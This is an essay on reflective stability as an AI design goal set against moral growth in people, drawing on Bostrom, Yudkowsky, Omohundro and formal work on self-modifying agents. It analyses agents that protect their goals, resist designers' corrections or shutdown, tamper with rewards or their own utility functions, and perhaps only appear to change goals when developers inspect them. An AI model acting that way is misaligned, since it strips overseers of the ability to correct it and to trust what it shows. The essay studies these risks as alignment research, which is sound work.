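# Reflective stability as a design goal for AI and moral growth as an ideal for people

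## Two standards for a change of values

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. Researchers who plan for self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) have long wanted a machine's goals to be stable in this way, so that a machine that can rewrite its own code would still pursue the same goals after every rewrite. Moral growth is an improvement in a person's or a society's values, though people disagree about what counts as an improvement. Many of the same researchers hope for moral growth in people, and some build that hope into their plans for AI.

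Both ideals appear in the space of two pages in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The draft dates from 2011, when Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and Yudkowsky worked on the goals of self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case for stability begins as a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written that nobody can control intelligence, because intelligent entities will get round any barrier. They grant the premise and suppose that a clever machine has free access to its own source code and can turn itself into anything it wants to be. They argue that it still does not follow that the machine will want to become hostile. Their example is Gandhi, who did not want to kill people. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to, because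 he would foresee the killings and judge them by the values he has now. They think it likely that most self-modifying minds will have stable goals for the same reason, and that the initial choice of design can therefore have lasting effects.

They therefore advise researchers to prefer approaches to AI that seem more likely to produce agents whose goals stay predictable through many rounds of self-improvement. Their own favourite is the Bayesian branch of AI, which rests on probability theory and the mathematics of rational choice. They prefer it to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection, though they admit that this is controversial. The large neural networks that now dominate the field belong to neither family.

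However, the chapter also warns that it could be "a very great tragedy" to create a mind that is stable in exactly those respects in which human ethics seems to move in a direction. Its example is a long-lasting artificial mind that Archimedes of Syracuse, the mathematician and engineer of the third century BC, might have built with the fixed moral code of his time. Ancient Greeks thought slavery acceptable, and as late as the nineteenth and twentieth centuries people disagreed about whether women and black people should vote. Later civilisations will probably find fault with the present one, partly for things that nobody now recognises as wrong. The chapter suggests that either compulsory schooling or letting children leave school at 18 might come to look like child abuse.

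Making that mind unstable would not have helped. The Greeks could not have improved their ethics by changing it at random, since most random changes to a moral code would strike us as folly or gibberish. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the problem with chess. Deep Blue's programmers could not play as well as their machine, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. They succeeded because the rules of chess define a win, and the machine could search for moves that led to one. Nobody has yet written down what counts as winning in ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore ask how an AI that Archimedes programmed, with no more moral expertise than he had, could recognise at least some of modern ethics "as moral progress as opposed to mere moral instability".

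### Agents, values and self-modification

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve some goal. Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist whose work Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite for their claim about stable goals, uses roughly this definition in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. He applies it to any intelligent system, whatever its goal or machinery. A shopper who drives to the supermarket for chocolate is an agent in this sense, and so is a chess program. Saying that a machine "wants" something means only that its choices steer towards that thing, whether or not the machine has feelings.

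A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper who wants chocolate pockets the car keys and gets ready to leave, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the store. The shopper takes the keys back out, because they were valuable only as a means of getting chocolate. The shopper still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza.

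A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky's example is a sister with pneumonia. Her brother gives the outcome in which she lives a utility of 1 and the outcome in which she dies a utility of 0. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

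EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

Giving her penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it.

His terminal values are in U and his beliefs are in P, and a change in either can produce the same behaviour. Suppose he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, so that the two probabilities trade places. He will withhold the drug because he wants his sister to live. Suppose instead that his beliefs stay the same but his utilities trade places, so that her death scores 1. He will again withhold the drug, because withholding it has an expected utility of 0.7 and giving it has an expected utility of 0.1. A doctor can persuade him to give the drug in the first case by correcting his belief, but that won't work in the second case because he already agrees with the doctor about penicillin.

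People's ends are rarely easy to tell apart from their means. English uses "want" both for an end, such as saving a sister, and for a means, such as giving her an injection, and Yudkowsky thinks the human mind blurs the distinction about as badly. Two people who disagree about a gun ban may both want less crime and differ only about what a ban would do. Yudkowsky doubts that a disagreement over female circumcision is factual in that way. The historical cases are uncertain for the same reason. Someone who turned against slavery may have learned something about enslaved people, or begun to care about them, or both, and may not have known which.

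An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) or instructions, or builds a successor to replace itself. Someone who practises touch-typing for a month does a modest version of this, changing how she will write every later letter but not her reasons for writing. Omohundro stresses that such improvements are very attractive to a machine because they benefit it for its whole future, and that a mistaken change to its goals would last just as long. He imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against everything it had wanted. A book-lover that foresaw this change would have Gandhi's reason to prevent it. It would have no such reason to avoid true information, which can only help it look after books, so an agent can preserve its goals however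 much it learns.

### Progress or instability

Yudkowsky had used Archimedes once before, in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, a thought experiment from 2007. Archimedes has a telephone to the present, but it transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of the caller's words. A caller who recommends votes for women is repeating what her own culture considers wise, so Archimedes hears his culture's equivalent, which is advice to install a virtuous tyrant. If she argues carefully for equality before the law, he hears an equally careful argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, because she knew her conclusion before she built the argument. He hears a doubt about his culture's methods only if she sincerely doubts the methods of her own.

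The device is artificial, but it illustrates a real puzzle. Somebody must once have gone from accepting slavery to opposing it without setting out to. Yudkowsky writes, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there." It follows that a list of today's best moral opinions is a poor thing to build into a machine, because Archimedes would have built in the best opinions of his own day. The 2011 chapter likewise warns against inventing a "super" version of one's own civilisation's ethics.

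Progress and instability are hard to tell apart even over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including the years of life they stood to gain, their dependent children and their past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to these six choices 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

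Some of these participants seemed to move towards a simpler rule based on fewer features. Others varied without any pattern. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer were less consistent, which suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore the effects of fatigue. They concede that records of people's choices are a poor guide to how and why the people changed. For example, someone might adopt a simpler rule after considering what matters, or out of boredom after dozens of decisions about kidney patients.

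A survey about kidneys is a much smaller example of changing values than the abolition of slavery. A longer record would show whether the changes had a direction, but that would not be enough to show moral growth, because a society can also become steadily crueler.

In a more recent form of the Archimedes worry, an AI holds people's own values in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in a space of possible values, and the assistant keeps an estimate M of that point. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, and the assistant's influence moves V a fraction α of the way towards M. Because M is an average over the past, the assistant pulls its user back towards their earlier values. E is the set of values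 that would serve people best in their current circumstances. It shifts as circumstances change, by slow drift or in sudden shocks, and people move towards it as they learn from experience.

When α is strong and does not adapt, people can keep their older values and fail to adjust, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. Their model also allows for a "trust trap". People use the assistant more the better it matches them, whether or not either matches the world, so both can drift away from the world while trust stays high.

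All this depends on E, the point towards which the model assumes values do well to move. The model defines E by fit with present conditions. The paper disclaims any ethical prescription and notes that resisting a social process may sometimes be morally necessary. Syracuse in the time of Archimedes had its own E, and a slaveholder's values may have fitted it well. So the model cannot distinguish progress from instability, but it does show how constancy in a machine could slow growth in the people who rely on it.

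Leaving an AI's values open does not remove the difficulty. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of attempts to fix an AI's values in advance, raises but does not answer the question of how to distinguish healthy development from manipulation or value drift when values are left open. Value drift is a change that is not an improvement by the standard in use or that nobody would endorse.

### Will, should and should not

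Why would people who want a machine's values to survive its own reflection hope that reflection will change human values? Yudkowsky (2004) expressed both wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked for a goal system that keeps something invariant through self-modification, and he also asked that the AI "encapsulate moral growth" by working from what humanity would want if it knew more and had grown further.

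The wish for stable values in AI and the wish for moral growth in people conflict only if they concern the same kind of value. Suppose someone wants a machine's terminal values to stay fixed and wants people to revise their instrumental values as they learn. That is a single standard, because a machine with fixed terminal values will revise its instrumental values too. There is a double standard when someone hopes reflection will change people's terminal values, meaning what they want for its own sake.

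It also helps to distinguish three claims: that machines will keep their goals, that machines should keep their goals, and that people should not hold all of theirs fixed. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, a bare list of positions from December 2008, has a separate entry for each. The first is a grim prediction that, by default, researchers with shallow insight will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own improvements, and then they freeze for good. The second entry describes what should be built instead, an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, with a guarantee that holds through a billion successive modifications. According to the third, programmers should not write their own opinions into the machine. Its values should come from the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species,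 the states in which people's moral judgments would settle once they had thought them through. This would be unnecessary if present human values were final.

The default case on that list is so bad because the machine does keep its goals. The prediction that machines will keep their goals is therefore not an argument that they should. It can equally be a warning, as when Omohundro says that a chess robot will resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. Designers who want particular values to last still have to secure them early, because the values on Yudkowsky's list may drift before they become fixed.

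Neither claim about machines settles anything about people. If somebody offered a slaveholder in ancient Syracuse a pill that would make him abhor slavery, he would have the same reason, by his own values, to refuse it as Gandhi had for refusing his. Yet almost everyone today would want the slaveholder to take it. A designer who asks for goal preservation wants the machine to refuse any pill that would change its values, and so needs some reason to be confident that those values are closer to Gandhi's than to the slaveholder's.

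## The prediction that rational agents keep their goals

Gandhi and the slaveholder would refuse their pills for the same reason, and that reason is not specific to humans. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this reason would lead almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the argument more carefully and made it part of his instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different terminal values will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the thesis as foundational to current discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

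### The argument and its premises

Bostrom needs only two sentences for the argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The agent chooses among its options by how well it expects them to serve the terminal values it has now.
2. Some of those values concern the future, and the agent expects to be still acting then.
3. Its later terminal values will steer its later actions.
4. A later self with different terminal values would do less for the present ones.
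5. The agent can foresee all this and can affect whether its values change.

It follows that the agent has a reason, now, to prevent the change.

The prediction also applies to agents whose values are unlike human ones. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only terminal value is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would have a reason to refuse an update that made it care only about calculating the decimals of pi, because the sand would then go uncounted. It could reach this conclusion without being fond of its goals, and it would still welcome a better method of counting.

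Before making this argument, Omohundro argues that machines will come to have utility functions at all. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without becoming better off by her own standards. Rivals can exploit a flaw like this, for example by offering her a series of bets that she will accept and is sure to lose on. A machine that can inspect itself has an incentive to remove every such flaw, including those that no rival has found yet. A theorem from economics shows that an agent without such flaws behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The machine's designers may have hidden that function in a complicated algorithm, so Omohundro expects the machine to work out its goals, write them down clearly and then guard them.

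Bostrom is more doubtful about this kind of tidying. An agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. His version of the argument does not need Omohundro's first stage, since a machine with somewhat muddled preferences can still foresee that a changed successor would neglect them. But the more muddled the preferences are, the less definite it is what the machine would be protecting.

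He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. People don't have a drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they want. A machine would protect its goals for the same kind of practical reason. Bostrom thinks this may be even more important for software than survival. A program can make exact copies of itself, so it has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something with the same terminal values continues to exist.

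### Reasons to change a goal

Bostrom gives four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its own terminal values. One arises when other agents can see its goals. Potential partners may refuse a profitable deal because they do not trust the agent to keep its word. It could then make keeping its earlier commitments a terminal value and let them verify the change. Omohundro describes a more aggressive version, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent changes its utility function so that it values retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when this sets back its other goals. It then shows the new function to possible attackers, who stay away if they believe it.

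An agent could also change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who have preferences about them. Or it may have its own preferences about its goals, such as a wish to become an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, a utility function takes up storage and computing time, so the agent may do better to delete any part that will almost certainly never affect a decision.

Some of the exceptions that Omohundro calls "odd cases" involve other agents, and these seem less odd for a machine that works among people. Developers who can examine an AI system, and retrain or replace it if they dislike what they find, have strong preferences about its goals and can act on them. Whether the machine should then change its goals or only appear to depends on how well the developers can see inside it.

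In most of these cases the agent still judges by its present values, and it changes because the change serves them better. The premise that a later self with different values would do less for the present ones is therefore false. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which is about self-preservation, shows how easily this kind of premise can fail when an agent has several final goals, since a means can serve one of them without serving the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. A machine that wants both to play chess and to please its owner might give up chess if the owner hated the game.

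Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. Sometimes they are only discovering what they valued all along. But someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one while expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already have a terminal value that involves becoming someone who cares about another in this way, or one that involves the experiences and social role of a parent. Either value would make the decision consistent with the prediction that rational agents keep their goals. However, such an explanation can always be supplied afterwards, and if every change of values is attributed to some deeper value, the prediction no longer rules anything out.

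### Three ways of scoring the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action consists of doing something in the world and choosing a utility function for the next step. The agent can choose any function. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but if an agent with this much freedom keeps its goals, a more limited agent of the same kind will too.

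Every step earns between 0 and 1 units of utility, and the agent tries to maximise the total over its whole future. To do so it has to predict what it will do later and decide which utility function to score the results by. The three kinds of agent differ on these two points:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
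- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, and it correctly predicts that a changed self will act on the changed function.

Suppose an agent will take ten steps. Under its current utility function, each step spent working gives 0.5 units of utility and each step spent idling gives none. Before the first step, the agent has one chance to rewrite the function so that idling gives 1 unit per step and working gives none.

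| Agent | Its score for keeping the function | Its score for rewriting | What it does | Result by the original function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites, then idles | 0 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | 5 or 0 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps the function and works | 5 |

The hedonistic agent compares ten steps of work at 0.5 with ten steps of idling at 1, and prefers to idle. The ignorant agent expects to work for all ten steps whether or not it rewrites its function, so it is indifferent between the two options. If it does rewrite, it will idle, which it did not predict. The realistic agent foresees the idling and uses its present function to score it at zero. Everitt and colleagues also discount the future, multiplying each later step by a further factor between 0 and 1. That would shrink the totals in the table without changing any of the choices.

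Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess program that sends its moves to the board as text and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the text interface lets one command replace the program's utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that this replacement is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no other plan can score higher. Afterwards the program has no reason to play well. At worst, it acts only to survive and keep its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down.

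An ignorant agent is dangerous in a clumsier way, because it may destroy its own circuits without understanding that this matters. Designers tend to build one when they think of the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step. It assumes that the agent's first policy, its rule for choosing actions, is the best possible by its original utility function. If the next policy would do worse after some observation, switching to it would lower the agent's expected score, because the agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring. An agent that chooses optimally would not make that switch, so the next policy must be as good as the first by the original function. The same reasoning applies to each policy after that. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues show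 that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes at most harmless changes to itself, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

So Omohundro's conclusion holds only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent's self-modifications and that the agent's utility doesn't depend on them, which excludes several of Bostrom's exceptions. Nobody in the model can reward the agent for changing its goals. If somebody offered to do 6 units' worth of honest work in return for the rewrite, a realistic agent would accept, because it could earn only 5 by working.

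The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still tamper with the board program to get rewards without winning. This would satisfy its utility function, which depends only on rewards, but the program would be useless to anyone who wanted it to play chess.

### The timing problem

Philosophers have challenged the argument's central premise that dropping a goal is irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to cover agents with any ends. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal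 it has.

The ten-step agent illustrates their point. Before the rewrite, its goal is honest work, and it has not yet missed any. After the rewrite it idles, but work is no longer its goal. It never fails at a goal while it has that goal. If means-rationality rules out only failures of that kind, it does not rule out the rewrite.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the agent still wants honest work done when it decides whether to rewrite its goals, and it can see that one option leads to 5 units of that work and the other to none. If it chooses none, it fails to take the means to an end it still has. People often want things to happen at times when they will no longer want anything. A woman who makes a will so that her grandchildren can go to university wants them to go after she is dead. It would be strange to tell her that she has no reason to sign it because she won't be alive to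 be disappointed.

Her will suggests that the dispute is about what it means to have a goal. If an agent wants the world to be in a certain state, it doesn't matter to the agent whether it will still want that state when the time comes. An agent could instead want only to avoid failing at whatever goals it has at the time. That agent would expect no failures with or without the rewrite, so it would be indifferent, like the ignorant agent but for a different reason.

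The defence therefore succeeds for realistic agents, which by definition score the whole future by their present function. But Southan and colleagues make a claim about rational agents in general, and they are right that rationality alone does not determine how an agent counts a future in which its goals have changed. Anyone who predicts that a particular machine will protect its goals has to show that it is a realistic agent.

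### Goals that change with understanding

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the argument also has too rigid a picture of goals. Engineers call a car autonomous when it can find its way without help, even though someone else has decided its purpose. Philosophers since Kant have used the word in a stronger sense, to mean the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense. He argues that a general AI develops an understanding of the world and of itself, as a human being does, and "may very well come to modify its final goal" as that understanding grows. He claims only that this is possible, not that anyone could build such a machine today.

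One case Totschnig discusses is Bostrom's best-known imaginary machine, whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as it can. The machine needs some concept of a paper clip, and Totschnig finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could not widen this concept to take account of what paper clips are for. He also thinks that goals get their authority from values, so an agent can reinterpret or drop a goal in light of its values.

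But understanding what something is for does not oblige anyone to care about it. A stamp collector knows that stamps are for paying postage, and still buys used ones that can't be used to mail a letter. Bostrom defends a general form of this reply, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

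This reply would defeat a claim that an intelligent machine must revise its goal, but it is weaker against Totschnig's claim that a machine may do so, especially if the goal was vague to begin with. "Serve humanity," for example, does not specify anything to measure. A machine working out what the phrase means might reach an interpretation very different from its first, and its designers could disagree about whether it had changed its goal or come to understand it.

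Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, replied to Totschnig in a commentary that disagrees with both sides, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and so rigid about paper clips, but does not think this proves that no such thing could exist. She describes a machine that makes paper clips to serve humanity and starts making something else when it judges that the world has enough of them. It never changes its goal of serving humanity, and Dennis sees no clear reason to deny that it is fully autonomous. In the terms of this reference, the machine has revised an instrumental value and kept a terminal one.

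She then rejects the claim that a rational agent will never choose an action that changes its utility function. Such an agent relies on a model of the world, and a perfect model would have to be as complicated as the world. So an agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might still choose one that does. Dennis adds that practical systems are unlikely to be pure maximisers. With little time or memory, a machine may do better to take a good enough action than to search for the best one. In some systems from the planning tradition of AI, a goal is either achieved or not, as in "make enough paper clips".

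Suppose the ten-step agent accepts the first plan it finds that is worth at least 2 units by its present function. Working for four steps and then rewriting its function to idle for the other six is worth exactly 2, so the agent may choose that plan knowing what it will do. Dennis notes that such methods in general can be redescribed as maximising, and here that means giving the agent a function that stops rising once the total reaches 2. The prediction still fails, because an agent with that function is indifferent to what happens to its goals after the fourth step.

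Mistakes are a weaker objection to the argument than good-enough choices are. An agent that changes its goals by accident was still trying to keep them, and Omohundro expects machines to study themselves closely before altering anything. Still, a realistic agent would sometimes accept the risk of such an accident. Suppose an upgrade would raise its honest work from 0.5 to 0.8 units a step, but had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting its goals so that it did no honest work. Over ten steps, the agent can expect 0.9 × 8, or 7.2, units with the upgrade and 5 without it. It should take the upgrade, and would do so at any risk of corruption below 37.5 percent. A machine that accepted many such upgrades in a row could easily lose its original goals even if every decision was sound.

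### When the world turns out to be different

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, sees a conflict between an intelligent agent's reasons to keep its goals and its reasons to improve its picture of the world. He grants that goal retention sounds plausible but asks what evidence there is for it. He notes that children become much more intelligent as they grow up and do not always keep their childhood goals. He also sees hints that more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to new insights.

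This evidence bears only indirectly on the argument, because no child can inspect its future goals and accept or reject them. But it shows that a mind can become more capable through a process that does nothing to preserve its goals, and a machine could develop this way before it could control its own changes.

Tegmark's second comparison is with evolution. Human genes were selected for making copies of themselves, yet people who understand this still use contraceptives. He suggests that a machine might likewise come to find the goal its programmers gave it banal, and look for loopholes. But as Tegmark himself says, people are loyal to a jumble of emotional preferences, such as a desire for sex, which evolution gave them because these usually led to children. People who use contraceptives keep those preferences, so they aren't betraying a goal of their own. The comparison is therefore a warning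 that designers may intend one goal and produce a machine with another, but it is no reason to expect the machine to abandon the goal it actually has.

Tegmark's third case is much harder to answer. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what it should do next. He fears that any goal framed in today's terms, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist.

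If the AI reads its goal literally, every future now contains zero saved souls. All its options tie, including acquiring some other goal, so it has no reason to keep the one it has. But an AI that still allowed a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist would let that chance settle every decision, because nothing else counts for it.

The AI might also look for something in its new picture of the world that corresponds to a soul. Peter de Blanc wrote about this predicament in 2011 under the name of an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's stock of ideas about what exists. Bostrom, citing him in a footnote, says that an agent whose ontology changes might rewrite its goal in order to carry it over into the new one. One simple way to do this uses a table of translations. For each state *n* in the new picture, the table gives the probability T(*s* | *n*) that it corresponds to the state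 *s* in the old one. The new utility function is then

U′(*n*) = Σ U(*s*) × T(*s* | *n*)

where the sum runs over all the old states. If the AI had merely learned that water is made of molecules, the translation would be easy. Souls are another matter. One table might count everyone who lived compassionately as a soul saved, while another counted everyone who died at peace, and the two would favour different plans. The old function U cannot choose between them, because it assigns numbers only to states in the old picture. For as long as that choice is open, the premise that an agent judges its options by its present values gives no verdict.

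A designer could try to avoid the crisis by stating the goal in physical terms, such as the arrangement of particles or the computing power of the universe. Tegmark expects such goals to stay well defined however much the machine learns. He knows of none that would also be desirable, and fears that a superintelligent machine with a goal of this kind could pursue it better without humans.

### What remains of the prediction

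Omohundro's argument supports only a conditional prediction, which is narrower than his claim about "almost all systems". If a realistic agent's utility function still makes sense in its current picture of the world, and nobody offers the agent enough to make a change worthwhile, it will refuse any rewrite that it expects to serve its present goals less well. The argument doesn't show how many machines will be agents of this kind, which depends on how people build and train them.

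Where the condition holds, the result can be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a utility function they got wrong. Some designs try to avoid this by having the machine learn its utility function from evidence. But if the function itself changes as the machine learns, a realistic agent will judge the future by its current function, so it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

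## Stability as something designers aim for

Goal preservation can work against a machine's designers, because it gives a realistic agent a reason to stop learning. Some designers have nevertheless made stability a requirement. They want more than goals to stay stable, because a machine that rewrites itself could also discard its method of making decisions or a limit on how hard it tries.

### Consistent, stable and good

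An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve of a successor that thinks as it does in that respect. Reflective stability is stronger, requiring that the agent would build only successors that do. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that settles for any good-enough plan.

Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to produce more than 100 paper clips. It expects 120 from building another satisficer and a billion from building a maximiser, which looks for the plan with the highest expected number. Both plans pass the threshold, so it would accept either. The satisficer is consistent, because it would accept a successor like itself, but it is not stable, because it might build the maximiser. The maximiser would not change back, because it would expect a satisficer to make fewer paper clips.

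Some ways of thinking are not even consistent. Yudkowsky says that causal decision theorists, agents that choose whichever action will have the best effects, may build something slightly saner than themselves. Such a machine might need a loan tomorrow from a lender who can read its program. Once it had the money, repaying would bring it no benefit, so it wouldn't repay. The lender would foresee this and refuse. Tonight, however, the machine can see that it would get the loan if it turned itself into a machine that repays its debts, so it has a reason to stop being a causal decision theorist.

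An agent that wants only paper clips is consistent and has a stable goal, because it would build only other paper-clip maximisers. Yudkowsky notes that readers may confuse stability with goodness, or may want unstable agents because it seems bad for a paper-clip maximiser to stay one. But an unstable paper-clip maximiser would be unlikely to start caring about people, just as the Greeks would have been unlikely to improve their ethics by changing it at random.

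Stability preserves whatever is there, including the designers' mistakes. A self-improving machine will probably correct some mistakes unprompted. If it has trouble with general relativity, loses at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, the fault gets in its way whatever its goals are. But a machine that wants paper clips instead of human flourishing can pursue paper clips without difficulty, so Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that the machine won't correct that mistake. He thinks the same is true of a bad decision theory. The causal decision theorist's replacement may be stable and still behave in ways that its designers dislike.

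A moral outlook that corrects itself can become stable without becoming good. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* considers a process that revises a morality until the revised morality calls for no further change. The result doesn't have to be acceptable by the values the process started with. Such a process has many possible end points, and if it goes wrong, it will still end in something "self-referentially stable, but not nice". So someone who no longer wants to change any moral opinion may have finished growing or may be stuck.

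### A requirement since 2004

In his 2004 plan for extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky listed three requirements for a Friendly AI, his term for one that is safe and beneficial. The first is solving the technical problem of maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". An invariant is something that stays the same through every change. The other two are choosing something nice for the AI to do and designing an invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

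He considered the last of these the hard part, and called keeping the invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He illustrated the difficulty with machines that keep their invariants perfectly. One machine's invariant is a reward button that people press when the machine pleases them, and it fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing total reward. Another learns to make people smile and covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

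Yudkowsky regarded stability as necessary but far from sufficient. His list of ways to wipe out humanity includes building a self-modifying system that works by chance and has no invariant target, as in directed evolution. It also includes building a machine that does keep an invariant, without understanding enough to choose one that does what the programmer thinks it does.

Ten years later, the straightforward problem was still open. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to create an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent will help its programmers improve it, since the first version is bound to contain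 mistakes. They want people to understand why confidence in the machine is justified, beyond seeing that it appears to work. They argue that this theory should come before the machine because mistakes could kill people.

Much of the difficulty arises because people may build a superintelligent machine indirectly, by first building a less capable one that improves itself or designs a successor. The outcome then depends on how well the first machine judges the next. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Programmers can verify that a drone's software obeys rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has far more freedom and will think of strategies that nobody expected. A machine can't check in advance everything that a smarter successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs some general reason to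 trust the successor.

Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a separate paper by the two researchers on making the first agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. The proofs in this line of work start from simplified agents that trust only what they can prove.

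Like Everitt and colleagues, Soares and Fallenstein treat goal preservation as a danger. They add that a machine that learns its values would still have a reason to resist changes to its learning method, even if that method were flawed. They therefore want a machine that pursues its goal reliably and is also willing to accept correction. Yudkowsky had wanted something similar in 2004, when he wrote of a "correctable utility function" that would remain correctable through self-modification.

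By 2016 this was no longer MIRI's only programme. In a July update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, to distinguish it from a second one that it would pursue in parallel. The renamed agenda still included Vingean reflection. The second agenda was about learning systems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) focuses on specifying the right objective and on avoiding harm when the objective is imperfect. Neither problem is about self-modification, although a machine that rewrites itself would have both.

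### Why the prediction is not enough

The prediction that rational agents will protect their goals covers only agents that judge the future by a fixed utility function, and real systems may have no such function. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, a 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned the common assumption that a general AI will have one unchanging goal directing all its other abilities. A machine without such a goal has no fixed standard for accepting or rejecting a successor, so anyone who wants a particular value to last in it must find another way to secure that value.

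The post also weakens the case for the requirement. If capable machines don't need a fixed goal, designers don't have to give them one, and those who worry about Archimedes may prefer not to. But they would still need to say what should guide the machine's changes.

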